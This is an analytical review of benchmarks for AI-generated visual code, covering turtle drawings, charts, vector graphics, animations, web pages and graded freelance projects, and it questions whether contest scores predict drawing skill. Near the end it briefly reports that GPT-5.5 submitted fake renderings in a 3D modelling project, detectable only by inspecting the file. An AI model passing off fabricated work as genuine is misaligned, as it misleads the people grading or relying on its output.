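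The extra training also made the models worse at short text problems. Qwen2-VL 72B solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval+ before the training and 67.7% after it. On MBPP+, which adds tests to MBPP in the same way, its score fell from 77.5% to 73.5%. The 7B model's score on HumanEval+ fell much further, from 70.7% to 28.0%. Wen and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, a common effect of training a model heavily on one kind of task. Despite its high score on HumanEval+, the original 72B model solved only about one in eight of the school drawings.

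### Why hand-drawn pictures stayed hard

For the hand-drawn set, a person with no professional drawing skills copied each school picture on an iPad. The reference solutions stayed the same, so a program passes only if it draws the original, clean picture. The model has to infer the intended shape, since a program that reproduced a wobbly square would fail.

The extra training did not help Qwen2-VL 72B with the hand-drawn tasks. It solved eight of them before the training and seven after. Every picture in the training collection came from running a program, so its lines were perfectly straight and its angles exact. As the team trained Pixtral 12B on more of this data over successive rounds, its score on the clean school tasks kept rising, but its score on the hand-drawn ones levelled off after the first round.

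Pixtral 12B solved ten hand-drawn tasks when its training data included the written descriptions and none when it didn't. This is probably because a model that first describes a rough outline as a square can then draw the square and ignore the roughness, an explanation Wen and colleagues also favour. They suggest adding random noise and distortion to the training pictures, so that a model is trained on imperfect lines before the test.

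Qwen2.5-VL, however, solved two more tasks from the hand-drawn copies than from the clean pictures. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o4-mini dropped from 37 tasks to 29, o3 from 41 to nine and GPT-5 from 28 to one. A token limit may have caused some of these drops. The reasoning models had 8,192 tokens for their reasoning and answer together, and a model that used them all on reasoning would return no program. But o4-mini solved 29 of the 102 sketches under the same limit.

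## Datasets for charts, vector images, animations and web pages

A drawing of a flower only has to look right, but much professional visual work also has to be correct in ways that a glance doesn't reveal. Charts, vector images, animations and web pages each have their own datasets, most of which test appearance better than these other kinds of correctness.

### Charts and the data behind them

A charting program processes the data before drawing it, so a mistake in the processing can still produce a tidy chart. For example, a program meant to plot a shop's average sale in each month might add up the sales instead. If every month had the same number of sales, the bars would have the right proportions and only the numbers on the axis would be wrong.

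PandasPlotBench covers simple charts. In each of its 175 tasks, the model receives a description of a table held in Pandas, a Python library for tabular data, and writes code to plot it. In *Drawing Pandas*, Galimzyanov, Titov and colleagues (2024) used artificially generated tables so that models could not have seen them in training. Models from 2024 did well with Matplotlib and Seaborn, the most popular plotting libraries, but about 22% of their Plotly programs failed. Much shorter instructions gave nearly the same results, as long as the model still had the table's description.

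These charts are easy for newer models. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran PandasPlotBench for *PlotCraft*, every program Claude Opus 4.1 wrote worked. Their own benchmark has 491 harder charts to draw, using 140 real datasets with about 462 million rows in total. The tasks range from one standard chart to a grid of charts that each combine several types. In a second set of tasks, the model has to improve a bad version of each chart. Experts made the bad versions by adding faults such as overlapping labels to a weaker model's drafts, then wrote requests to correct them.

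A program that crashes or draws nothing scores zero. A model judge gives each of the others up to four marks for following the request and up to ten for the quality of the chart.

| Model | PandasPlotBench: programs that ran | PlotCraft, new charts: programs that ran | PlotCraft, all tasks: average score out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 76.2% | 6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.3% | 68.8% | 6.20 |
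| Grok 4 | 94.6% | 64.5% | 5.65 |
| GPT-5 | 82.9% | 69.9% | 5.38 |
| Kimi K2 | 95.4% | 60.1% | 5.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.3% | 4.39 |

Crashes account for much of the difference between models. Dividing a model's marks on new charts by the share of its programs that ran gives its average for the charts it drew, which is 8.4 out of 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.1. These figures suggest that Gemini was behind mainly because its code failed to run. They don't show that its charts were better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge and the tasks it completed may have been easier. Even the charts that Claude Opus 4.1 drew lost more than 40% of the marks, and the usual faults included overlapping elements, the wrong type of chart and ignored instructions.

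The judge scores nine qualities, but none is specifically the accuracy of the plotted numbers. A judge looking at a finished chart could hardly recalculate an average from thousands of rows, so it would probably miss the shop's mistake. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can miss even visible faults, such as slight overlaps.

### Three-dimensional and animated plots

*PlotGen-Bench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 710 plots of 30 types, collected from software galleries, question-and-answer sites and research papers. The model is given a picture of each plot and writes code to reproduce it. GPT-4o then scores the result out of 100 by comparing it with the original. GPT-5 did best, averaging 79.7 on static plots.

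GPT-5 scored 79.9 on the category that includes both three-dimensional plots and charts that combine several types, so the third dimension doesn't seem to be a particular obstacle. Animated plots are much harder. GPT-5 scored only 45.2 on them, although its code ran for 97.1% of them.

Some of these animations did not move. PlotGen-Bench detected them by comparing fingerprints of several frames, each recording the frame's broad pattern of light and dark. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did best, with movement in 74.3% of their animations. The paper's figures for GPT-5 conflict, since a table lists 60% of its animations as moving but the error analysis lists nearly 60% as still. PlotGen-Bench also has GPT-4o compare the first and last frames, but neither check would detect events in the wrong order between those frames.

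The benchmark also tests five plotting libraries, and the newest models still had trouble with an unfamiliar one. With Seaborn, 91.8% of GPT-5's programs ran, compared with 36.8% with Plotnine, though the percentages suggest that the Plotnine part has only 19 plots. A Plotnine program describes a chart as layers that link columns of data to positions, colours and sizes, while programs for most Python plotting libraries issue drawing commands one after another.

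In 27 further tasks, the model has to turn one type of chart into another, such as a bar chart into a line chart, without changing the data. All of Claude Sonnet 4's programs ran, but they scored an average of 63.0, compared with 74.1 for copying plots, so running without an error is weak evidence that a chart is right.

### Vector images that someone will edit

People use vector formats such as SVG and TikZ partly because they can edit the picture later, so the code has to keep the parts of the picture separate. *SVGEditBench*, an early test of SVG editing, measured the average squared difference between the pixels of the edited image and the target. A logo made of separate shapes gets the same score on this measure as an identical-looking logo traced as a single outline.

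*SVGenius* (2025) tests whether models can understand, edit and generate SVG code, and sorts its images by complexity. It criticises earlier benchmarks for testing one ability at a time on simple images.

The best way to find out whether a drawing can be edited is to try to edit it. vTikZ, by Reux and colleagues, has models edit drawings that are already good, so it tests the models' editing rather than the drawings. It contains 100 edits to 45 TikZ drawings made by people, ten of animals and 35 scientific diagrams. Of the edits, 62 alter something, 25 add something and 13 remove something. The code for a drawing averages 63 lines.

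The bee that needs a third pair of wings shows why the structure of the code matters. The code loops through a list with two entries, "lower wing" and "upper wing", rather than giving the coordinates of every wing. It draws a pair for each entry, turned 32 degrees further than the last, so adding one entry draws the third pair. One of the mistakes Reux and colleagues illustrate is adding two entries, which gives the bee four pairs.

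GPT-4o was the best of the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025. With five attempts at each change, it always produced code that compiled. It edited all the right lines in about 60% of the tasks but made the right change in only 28%, and would have succeeded less often with one attempt. No other model got above 16%.

An annotator sorted 225 failed edits by cause, counting only code that compiled. In 67, the model did not find the part to change. In 65, it found the part but changed it wrongly, and in 41 it made only some of the change, such as deleting a container but leaving its contents. Another 19 edits made the right change but also altered something else. For example, a model told to make a shark blue sometimes coloured everything blue.

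GPT-4o made only one more successful edit when it also received a picture of the original drawing. A person would normally look at the picture first and then search the code for the part that draws the wings, but the model seems to have relied almost entirely on the code.

### Animations that explain mathematics

Grant Sanderson, who makes the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, wrote Manim, an animation library for Python. A Manim program creates objects such as curves, dots and formulas, and moves or changes them in sequence. The program can run without errors and still produce a misleading animation, for example by showing an effect before its cause.

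In *ManiBench* (2026), Oli took 12 problems from Sanderson's videos. One is about gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a curve by taking repeated steps downhill. The animation has to show a dot moving down the curve and the error falling as a result. An animation that lowers the error without moving the dot leaves out the step it was meant to explain.

Oli lists the events that each animation must show and defines an alignment score:

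alignment = Σ wᵢpᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance weight of event i, pᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and tᵢ is 1 if it happens at the right time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the moving dot has a weight of 0.9, the falling error 0.7 and a label 0.4. A program that leaves out the dot but gets the rest right scores 1.1/2.0, or 0.55.

This definition is sensible, but the published scores don't measure whether the animations meet it. Software searches the source code for words and patterns that suggest each event, and nobody has watched the animations. A program can contain all the right words and still show the events in the wrong order. Llama 3.1 8B had a perfect alignment score of 1.00, although only one of its 12 programs ran. Oli acknowledges this weakness and plans a human review.

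The share of programs that ran is more trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5 did best, with eight of the 12 programs running for each, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had four. None of the nine models produced a working animation of gradient descent or of the hairy ball theorem, which implies that nobody can comb a hairy ball completely flat.

Manim has two main versions, Sanderson's own and a community edition, and a program for one often fails in the other. For example, the command `ShowCreation` in Sanderson's version is `Create` in the community edition. Oli found 145 such differences in the code for the 12 videos. In an experiment with Gemma 3 27B, Oli listed the forbidden commands in the prompt. The model made no version errors with or without the list, although Oli reported that the list eliminated them, and none of its programs ran either way. When the model was shown one or two working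 programs, four of 36 attempts ran.

DTVBench has 102 tasks and adds a second system, Wolfram Mathematica, which produces interactive mathematical graphics. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *JanusCoder*, score each program by the formula

score = s_exec · (s_sim + s_align + s_faith)

where s_exec is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The other three range from 1 to 5. They measure how similar the code is to a reference solution, how well the output follows the instructions, and how plausible and correct the result looks. The highest possible score is 15.

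GPT-4o averaged 10.60 on the Manim tasks and 4.92 on the Wolfram tasks. JanusCoder-8B, a small model that Sun and colleagues trained on visual programming, scored 9.70 and 6.07. These averages hide how a model fails, because a model whose programs all run and score 5 gets the same result as one whose programs score 10 but run only half the time. The similarity score also penalises a correct animation that produces the same picture in a different way, a fault BLEU also had when researchers used it to grade ordinary programs.

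DTVBench doesn't score the order of events separately. Sun and colleagues treat the correctness of the result as a subjective judgment because model judges have trouble with moving and interactive output. PlotGen-Bench, ManiBench and DTVBench can all reject an animation that doesn't run, but none has a reliable automatic test of whether its events come in the right order.

### Rebuilding, editing and repairing web pages

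A screenshot of a web page shows its text and buttons but not the containers that group them, or how the layout should change on a narrower screen. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists these as two of the main difficulties in turning a design into code. A model can avoid both by fixing every element at its position in the screenshot. The page then looks right at that width, but its layout may break at others.

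*Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark of this kind built from real web pages. Earlier sets used simple or artificial ones. Its 484 pages come from a large web archive, and the model has to write code that reproduces each page from a screenshot. A separate set of 80 difficult pages is used to compare stronger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even the best models left out small elements and put parts of the layout in the wrong place. These results are more than two years old.

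Design2Code scores what the browser displays. In their survey of image-to-code work, Zhao and colleagues point out that this method works at large scale but favours appearance over function. They compared about 150 systems and found that a page's resemblance to its design was a poor guide to whether it worked or whether programmers could maintain it.

Developers also spend much of their time changing pages that already exist. *DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes 430 pages to rebuild from a picture, 359 to edit on request and 111 to repair. Models write the pages in plain HTML and CSS or in one of three frameworks, React, Vue and Angular, which provide ready-made structures for building pages. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of nine models from 2024 and early 2025.

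| | React | Vue | Angular | Plain HTML and CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt pages that compiled | 95.4% | 97.5% | 68.7% | No figure |
| Similarity of rebuilt pages to the design (CLIP) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Edits, marked out of 10 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Repairs, marked out of 10 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

Angular looks much harder than the others, probably because its code often didn't compile. If pages that didn't compile were scored as zero, the Angular pages that did compile averaged 0.88 in similarity, slightly higher than in React or Vue.

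The models also often failed to use reusable components, a fault that screenshots don't show. On the BBC's website, the items in a list of recent sports stories all have the same layout. A programmer would write the layout once and have the framework repeat it. One model wrote out every item separately in Vue, so changing the layout would mean changing every copy. Across the nine models, only 0.24% of the React pages, 5% of the Vue pages and 19% of the Angular pages used reusable components.

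Repairing a page was harder than editing one, partly because the model had to notice what was wrong. Five doctoral students had marked faults such as overlapping text, crowded buttons, and text too close in colour to its background. When Xiao and colleagues had the models identify these faults, GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 39.5%, and the average was 27.1%. One common failure in the repair tasks was leaving the page unchanged.

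Adding a screenshot to the code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average repair score only from 6.7 to 6.9 out of 10. With the screenshot alone, it averaged 5.8. Faults like these are obvious to anyone who looks at the page, so this suggests that the models got little from the image. GPT-4o's results on the TikZ drawings are consistent with this.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that models have trouble finding which lines to edit, based on the partial overlap between the models' changes and those in the reference solution. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the overlap was between 0.56 and 0.77, where 1 means changes in exactly the same places. This evidence is weaker than the repair results, because a page often allows the same change in more than one place and the judge gave these edits at least 8 out of 10. The students agreed with 95.5% of the judge's verdicts on edits.

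### Programs that people click on and play

*ArtifactsBench* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) covers interaction, which DesignBench leaves out. It contains 1,825 requests for games, simulations, SVG images, web applications, management systems and other small programs. Testing software opens each program in a browser, carries out a scripted interaction and takes a screenshot before, during and after it. A model judge receives the three screenshots, the code and a checklist for that request. The checklist has ten items, five about what the user sees and five about the code, each worth up to ten points.

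The table gives average scores for four models at four levels of interaction.

| Model | Static | Some movement | A lot of movement | Intensive interaction | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 56.4 | 58.1 | 54.9 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 51.2 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 37.7 | 40.3 | 35.0 | 38.0 |

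The Hunyuan team reports that every model did worst on intensive interaction and on complex projects such as management systems. The table only partly supports this, since DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same on intensive interaction as on static pictures. The other three models scored 4 to 6 points lower on intensive interaction than on static pictures, a smaller gap than the 19 points by which GPT-4o trailed Gemini overall.

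The drop may be small because three screenshots reveal little about whether a program works. In a chess game, they could show a pawn before and after a move, but not whether the game refuses illegal moves or recognises checkmate. The judge also reads the code, so it may catch some of these faults, but it would have to predict what the code does.

Models look less capable when the controls are tested directly. Sun and colleagues ran several models on InteractScience, in which a model builds an interactive scientific demonstration, such as a simulation with adjustable settings. GPT-4o's demonstrations scored 70.1 out of 100 for visual similarity to the originals and 27.2% for working functions. The scores are on different scales, but many of the demonstrations evidently looked much better than they worked.

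### Crashes, silent faults and the age of the results

The table compares the best model's success in getting code to run with the faults that remained afterwards.

| Kind of work | Best share of programs that ran | Typical faults in those that ran | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex charts (PlotCraft) | 76.2% | Overlaps, wrong layout, ignored instructions | 2025 |
| Animated plots (PlotGen-Bench) | 97.1% | No movement, or little likeness to the original | 2025 |
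| TikZ edits (vTikZ) | 100%, in five attempts | Change in the wrong place, or the wrong change | Early 2025 |
| Mathematical animations (ManiBench) | 66.7% | No reliable measurement | Early 2026 |
| Rebuilt Angular pages (DesignBench) | 75.9% | Wrong sizes, missing elements | Early 2025 |

Whether code ran depended heavily on the library. Models had the most trouble with Manim, Plotnine and Angular, where they confused versions or got the required structure wrong. This problem has probably shrunk the most since these tests, because the models usually had to write a whole program without running it, whereas a coding agent can now run its program, read the error message and try again. But in early 2025, the models in DesignBench fixed only 53% of the compilation errors that Xiao and colleagues gave them.

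Running the program doesn't expose the other faults, because a chart with overlapping labels produces no error message. The model has to look at the picture and notice what is wrong, and models from early 2025 did this badly. The ArtifactsBench scores are from mid-2025, and newer models have probably improved on them. In the more recent tests by Shi and colleagues, agents could run code, but every model still scored lower on user experience than on accuracy.

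## Whether drawing tasks need datasets of their own

Models from 2025 made many mistakes with charts, animations and web pages, but low scores alone don't justify separate datasets. The argument also depends on its second premise, that contest scores do not predict drawing skill. This premise is harder to check than the other three because checking it requires the same models' scores on both kinds of task.

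### The same models on both kinds of task

A direct test would give a few dozen models both contest problems and drawing tasks, then compare the two rankings. Nobody appears to have published one. *LTD-Bench* argues that models with impressive results on traditional benchmarks draw badly, but its results tables contain only drawing and recognition scores. Even if every model scored low on a drawing test, the test could still rank them exactly as a coding benchmark does.

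The available evidence comes from results that researchers collected for other purposes. GPT-5 wrote the solutions to 11 of the 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC finals, while GPT-4o, tested on LiveCodeBench Pro the same year, solved nothing above the easy tier. But on the 102 school turtle drawings, GPT-5 solved 28 and GPT-4o solved 27. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's contest system could submit repeatedly, and a token limit in the turtle test may have cut GPT-5's reasoning short. Still, the contest results alone would suggest a gap of more than one drawing. o4-mini beat GPT-4o by about 1,500 rating points on contest problems, but by ten drawings on the turtle test.

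The training experiment on Qwen2-VL is more informative because the researchers changed the models themselves. After training on generated turtle drawings, both the 72B and the 7B versions solved many more school drawings and fewer HumanEval+ problems. Counting each version before and after training gives four models. From best to worst on HumanEval+, they are the original 72B, the original 7B, the trained 72B and the trained 7B. On the drawings, these four come third, fourth, first and second. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is

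ρ = 1 − 6 · 16 / (4 · 15) = −0.6

The larger model beat the smaller one on both tests, before and after training, which suggests that some general ability helps with both. But the extra training was enough to reverse the overall order. These models are not typical, since the trained 7B solves only 28% of HumanEval+, too few for a useful coding assistant. Still, the experiment shows that the two skills can move in opposite directions. If they usually rise together, that may be because developers work on both.

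### The case that one score is enough

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's mathematics score predicts its coding rank nearly as well as another coding score does.

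Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between benchmarks. In one experiment, Ilić and Gignac found a single factor that contributed heavily to scores on every benchmark. They named it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor that psychologists have proposed for human intelligence.

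Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. One such sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. CadEval, in which models write code for three-dimensional objects, had a weight of 0.24, and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23. Code that describes shapes therefore seems to follow the general trend about as closely as bug fixing does.

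If turtle drawings and vector images behave like CadEval, a new drawing dataset would mostly reproduce an existing ranking of models, so building it, checking its tasks and running every new model on it would add little information.

This case depends partly on which benchmarks people compare. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) treats coding as a distinct ability because it found a rank correlation of 0.78 between HumanEval and MBPP. Both sets consist of short Python problems stated in text, so a high correlation is unsurprising. The same study found a correlation of only 0.26 between two multilingual benchmarks, Flores (translation) and TyDiQA (question answering). Two tasks in the same category can therefore rank models quite differently.

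### What a shared trend can hide

Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend on the range of models compared. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two in the same order, but models released within a few months of each other are much more likely to change order from one test to another.

A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. Let r be the correlation between general ability and drawing skill across all models. Now take a smaller group of models whose general ability varies only u times as much as it does in the whole collection. If drawing skill rises in a straight line with general ability, with even scatter around the line, the correlation within the group is

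r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.73 and u = 0.25, r′ is 0.26. This applies to someone choosing between the leading models, which score close together on most tests. They can infer from a general score that a 2026 model probably draws better than a 2023 model, but they can infer little about which current leader draws best.

*LTD-Bench*, which tests seven models, illustrates the effect. Its recognition tasks are its closest equivalent to a LeetCode-style test, since each has one right answer that software can check. The rank correlation between recognition and drawing is 0.79. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B rank sixth and seventh on both, and without them the correlation falls to 0.41.

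Neither figure is strong evidence on its own. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.79 among seven models is consistent with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.97. Adding LiveCodeBench scores for the same seven models would have the same problem. A usable answer would need several dozen models, many of them of similar strength.

Correlation also doesn't measure how well the models do. Suppose each new model solved two more of the 102 school drawings than the one before, while contest scores rose from 30% to 90%. The two rankings would agree perfectly, but the models could still fail most of the drawings. Someone who wants to know whether a model can draw a chart needs its score on drawing tasks as well as its rank, and can't get that score from a contest benchmark.

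Pass rates on different kinds of text-only coding can be only weakly correlated. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six programming languages on six kinds of task. Across the 54 combinations of model and language, pass rates for recognising a pattern in code and for understanding the code's purpose had a correlation of 0.74, but those for understanding purpose and for using a programming interface had a correlation of only 0.16. The median correlation for the 15 pairs of task types was 0.46. The combinations are not independent, so these figures are less precise than a sample of 54 suggests. They are still a reason to doubt that a contest score covers every kind of coding, let alone drawing.

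Epoch AI's analysis also found a weaker second component, which contrasts benchmarks in which models carry out tasks on a computer with tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were strongest at the computer tasks relative to their general ability, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. The component was only borderline statistically significant, but the contrast matters here because visual skill was one of the things the general trend failed to capture.

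Epoch AI proposes two explanations for the general trend. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds. To tell them apart, Epoch AI suggests checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follows the trend. Turtle graphics is a reasonable candidate because few people have a commercial reason to train a model on it, although the school exercises are on a public website.

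In a related proposal, the survey by Zhao and colleagues lists cross-task transfer testing among four directions for research on images and code. The aim is to find out whether models have "reusable visual-code skills". Researchers could train a model on turtle drawings and then test it on vector images, TikZ diagrams and charts without further training.

If training on one kind of drawing improved a model's performance on others, one good dataset could cover several kinds instead of each needing its own. The turtle experiment does not show whether this happens, because the researchers did not test the trained models on other kinds of drawing.

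The second premise therefore holds in a limited form. Contest scores probably separate models that are far apart in general ability, and a model far ahead in contests will usually draw better too. But the scores are a poor guide to how similar models rank, and they don't show how well any model draws.

### Other ways to get a drawing score

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that people need a separate score for drawing, and that score does not have to come from a separate dataset.

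One alternative is to add drawing tasks to an existing dataset. If 5% of LiveCodeBench's 511 problems, or about 26, were drawing tasks, a model that failed all of them would lose five points. That is more than the 2.3 points that separated first and seventh place on the Vals AI leaderboard in September 2026. But the total score alone would not show that the model lost those points on drawing tasks.

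Reporting the 26 tasks separately would solve that problem, but a score near 50% on 26 tasks has a standard error of about ten points. To be useful, the category would need several hundred tasks, its own scoring software and its own column in the results, which would effectively make it a separate drawing dataset. The main advantage of keeping it in the general set would be convenience, since developers who already run that set would also get the drawing score.

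Another option is to take tasks from real work, as Shi and colleagues did with their coding sessions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and judged their work by the standard expected of a person. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

None of the six models that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the employee standard. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch AI's general index, so leading on a combination of benchmarks did not guarantee acceptable work.

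Tasks like these are bound to be relevant, at least to the organisation that supplies them. But they reflect one employer's needs and, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, take more effort to grade than a standard benchmark. An average over design and research planning is also a poor measure of design ability. To get a drawing score, someone would again have to separate the visual tasks and collect enough of them.

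### Grading whole paid projects

The most ambitious alternative is to grade complete commercial projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each has a written brief, any files the freelancer started from, and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. One project is a set of five short animations that show off a pair of earbuds with replaceable batteries. Another is a browser game in which falling objects merge when they match.

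Three people compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues found detailed marking schemes inadequate, especially for design, because work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreeing was easy because nearly all the work was bad. The researchers expect agreement to fall as agents improve.

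Most of this work is visual. Of the 22 categories that Mazeika and colleagues name, 13 mainly involve making something to look at, including video, product design, architecture, illustration and web design. These 13 include at least five of the seven largest categories. The selection rules probably increased the visual share, because they removed back-end development, which is hard to evaluate in a web browser, and content writing, which models could already do well.

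In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. Of the agents' submissions, 45.6% had quality problems and 35.7% were incomplete. Some drawings were childlike arrangements of basic shapes, and some web games worked but had amateurish graphics. The few successes included logos, advertisements and interactive data visualisations. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, concluded that agents were good at creating things from scratch but bad at editing to a precise brief. In one project, the agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. It ignored the picture and submitted images of two new rings, which did not match each other.

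The rate then rose quickly. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives Claude Fable 5 a rate of 16.1% in July 2026, about twice the 8.3% of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluators had finished 218 of the 240 projects, but failing all the others would have lowered the model's rate only to 14.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

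Better models account for only part of the rise up to July. The software that ran the agents had gained a second agent, which acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction. Because it looks at the result, this agent addresses the weakness that the chart and web-page tests exposed. Claude Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

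The rise makes the 2025 results on drawing datasets look even more outdated. The list of categories suggests that visual projects might make up at least 60% of the index. If they do, Claude Fable 5.2 must have completed some of them to reach 41.3%. As contest scores improved, models evidently also became able to do some professional visual work.

The index is still a poor substitute for a drawing benchmark. Agents in the original tests could use tools that generate images and video, so an acceptable logo doesn't show whether a model can draw one in code. An agent can also fail because of a corrupt file or a missing document. In 2025, changing the software around GPT-5 raised its success rate from 0.8% to 1.7%, though that meant only two more projects.

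Grading also takes between 90 and 140 hours per agent, since each of the 240 projects is evaluated two or three times and an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. Automated judges are not yet good enough to replace the graders. According to 新智元, they put the models in roughly the right order but overestimated the rate of Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and that of GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a grader could detect only by opening the model file and inspecting its geometry.

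### What small drawing sets cost, and what they are good for

One problem with small drawing datasets that their builders don't always consider is that differences between models' scores may be due to chance. *LTD-Bench* has 111 drawing tasks, and the Youtu-Agent Team lists its small size and narrow range among its limitations. If two models each solve about three quarters of 111 tasks, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 11 points between them. GPT-4.1-mini's 4.6-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 on drawing is well within that range.

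Drawing sets also age quickly. Some become too easy, as PandasPlotBench did when every program by Claude Opus 4.1 ran without errors. Others go out of date because nobody runs new models on them. A leaderboard company has kept LiveCodeBench's scores current, but a university group that has published a paper on turtle graphics has little reason to keep paying for tests.

Training to the test is a greater danger with a narrow dataset than with a broad one. Hong and colleagues compare the practice to teaching a student to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The turtle team tripled the 72B model's score on the school drawings and reported the harm to its other coding skills. A company seeking a good turtle score to advertise could do the same and report only the gain. A low score on a narrow dataset is therefore stronger evidence of weakness than a high score is of ability.

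It is also unclear whether school turtle drawings matter to anyone's work. Professional designers don't write turtle programs, and Scale AI's account of the freelance projects suggests that the hard parts there were following long briefs and changing existing files, which turtle exercises don't involve. Turtle exercises do involve counts, angles and proportions, which floor plans and logos also need, but nobody has shown that models that improve at turtle drawings also improve at floor plans or logos. Until somebody tests this, a low turtle score is evidence of weakness at turtle drawings and, at most, a reason to suspect a wider problem with geometry. Datasets of charts or web pages are more clearly relevant because people request those directly.

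The best argument for the small sets is that they can isolate a single skill. When an agent's animation of the earbuds looks wrong, the agent may have misread the brief, misjudged a shape, used the software badly or run out of money. A turtle task removes most of these possibilities. Since the school exercises need only a few commands, a failure usually comes from reading the picture or turning it into code, and the researchers could tell which by reading the model's description of what it saw. This showed them that errors in reading the picture remained after the extra training, so anyone improving the model further would know to work on its vision.

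Small tasks also let researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. TurtleBench, for example, renamed the drawing commands without changing the pictures. This would be difficult with a freelance project, where changing the software or the brief would change many things at once. Once a turtle set exists, the only cost of testing another model on it is generating the model's answers, because software can grade them. All 823 tasks in TurtleAI can be graded this way, without human review.
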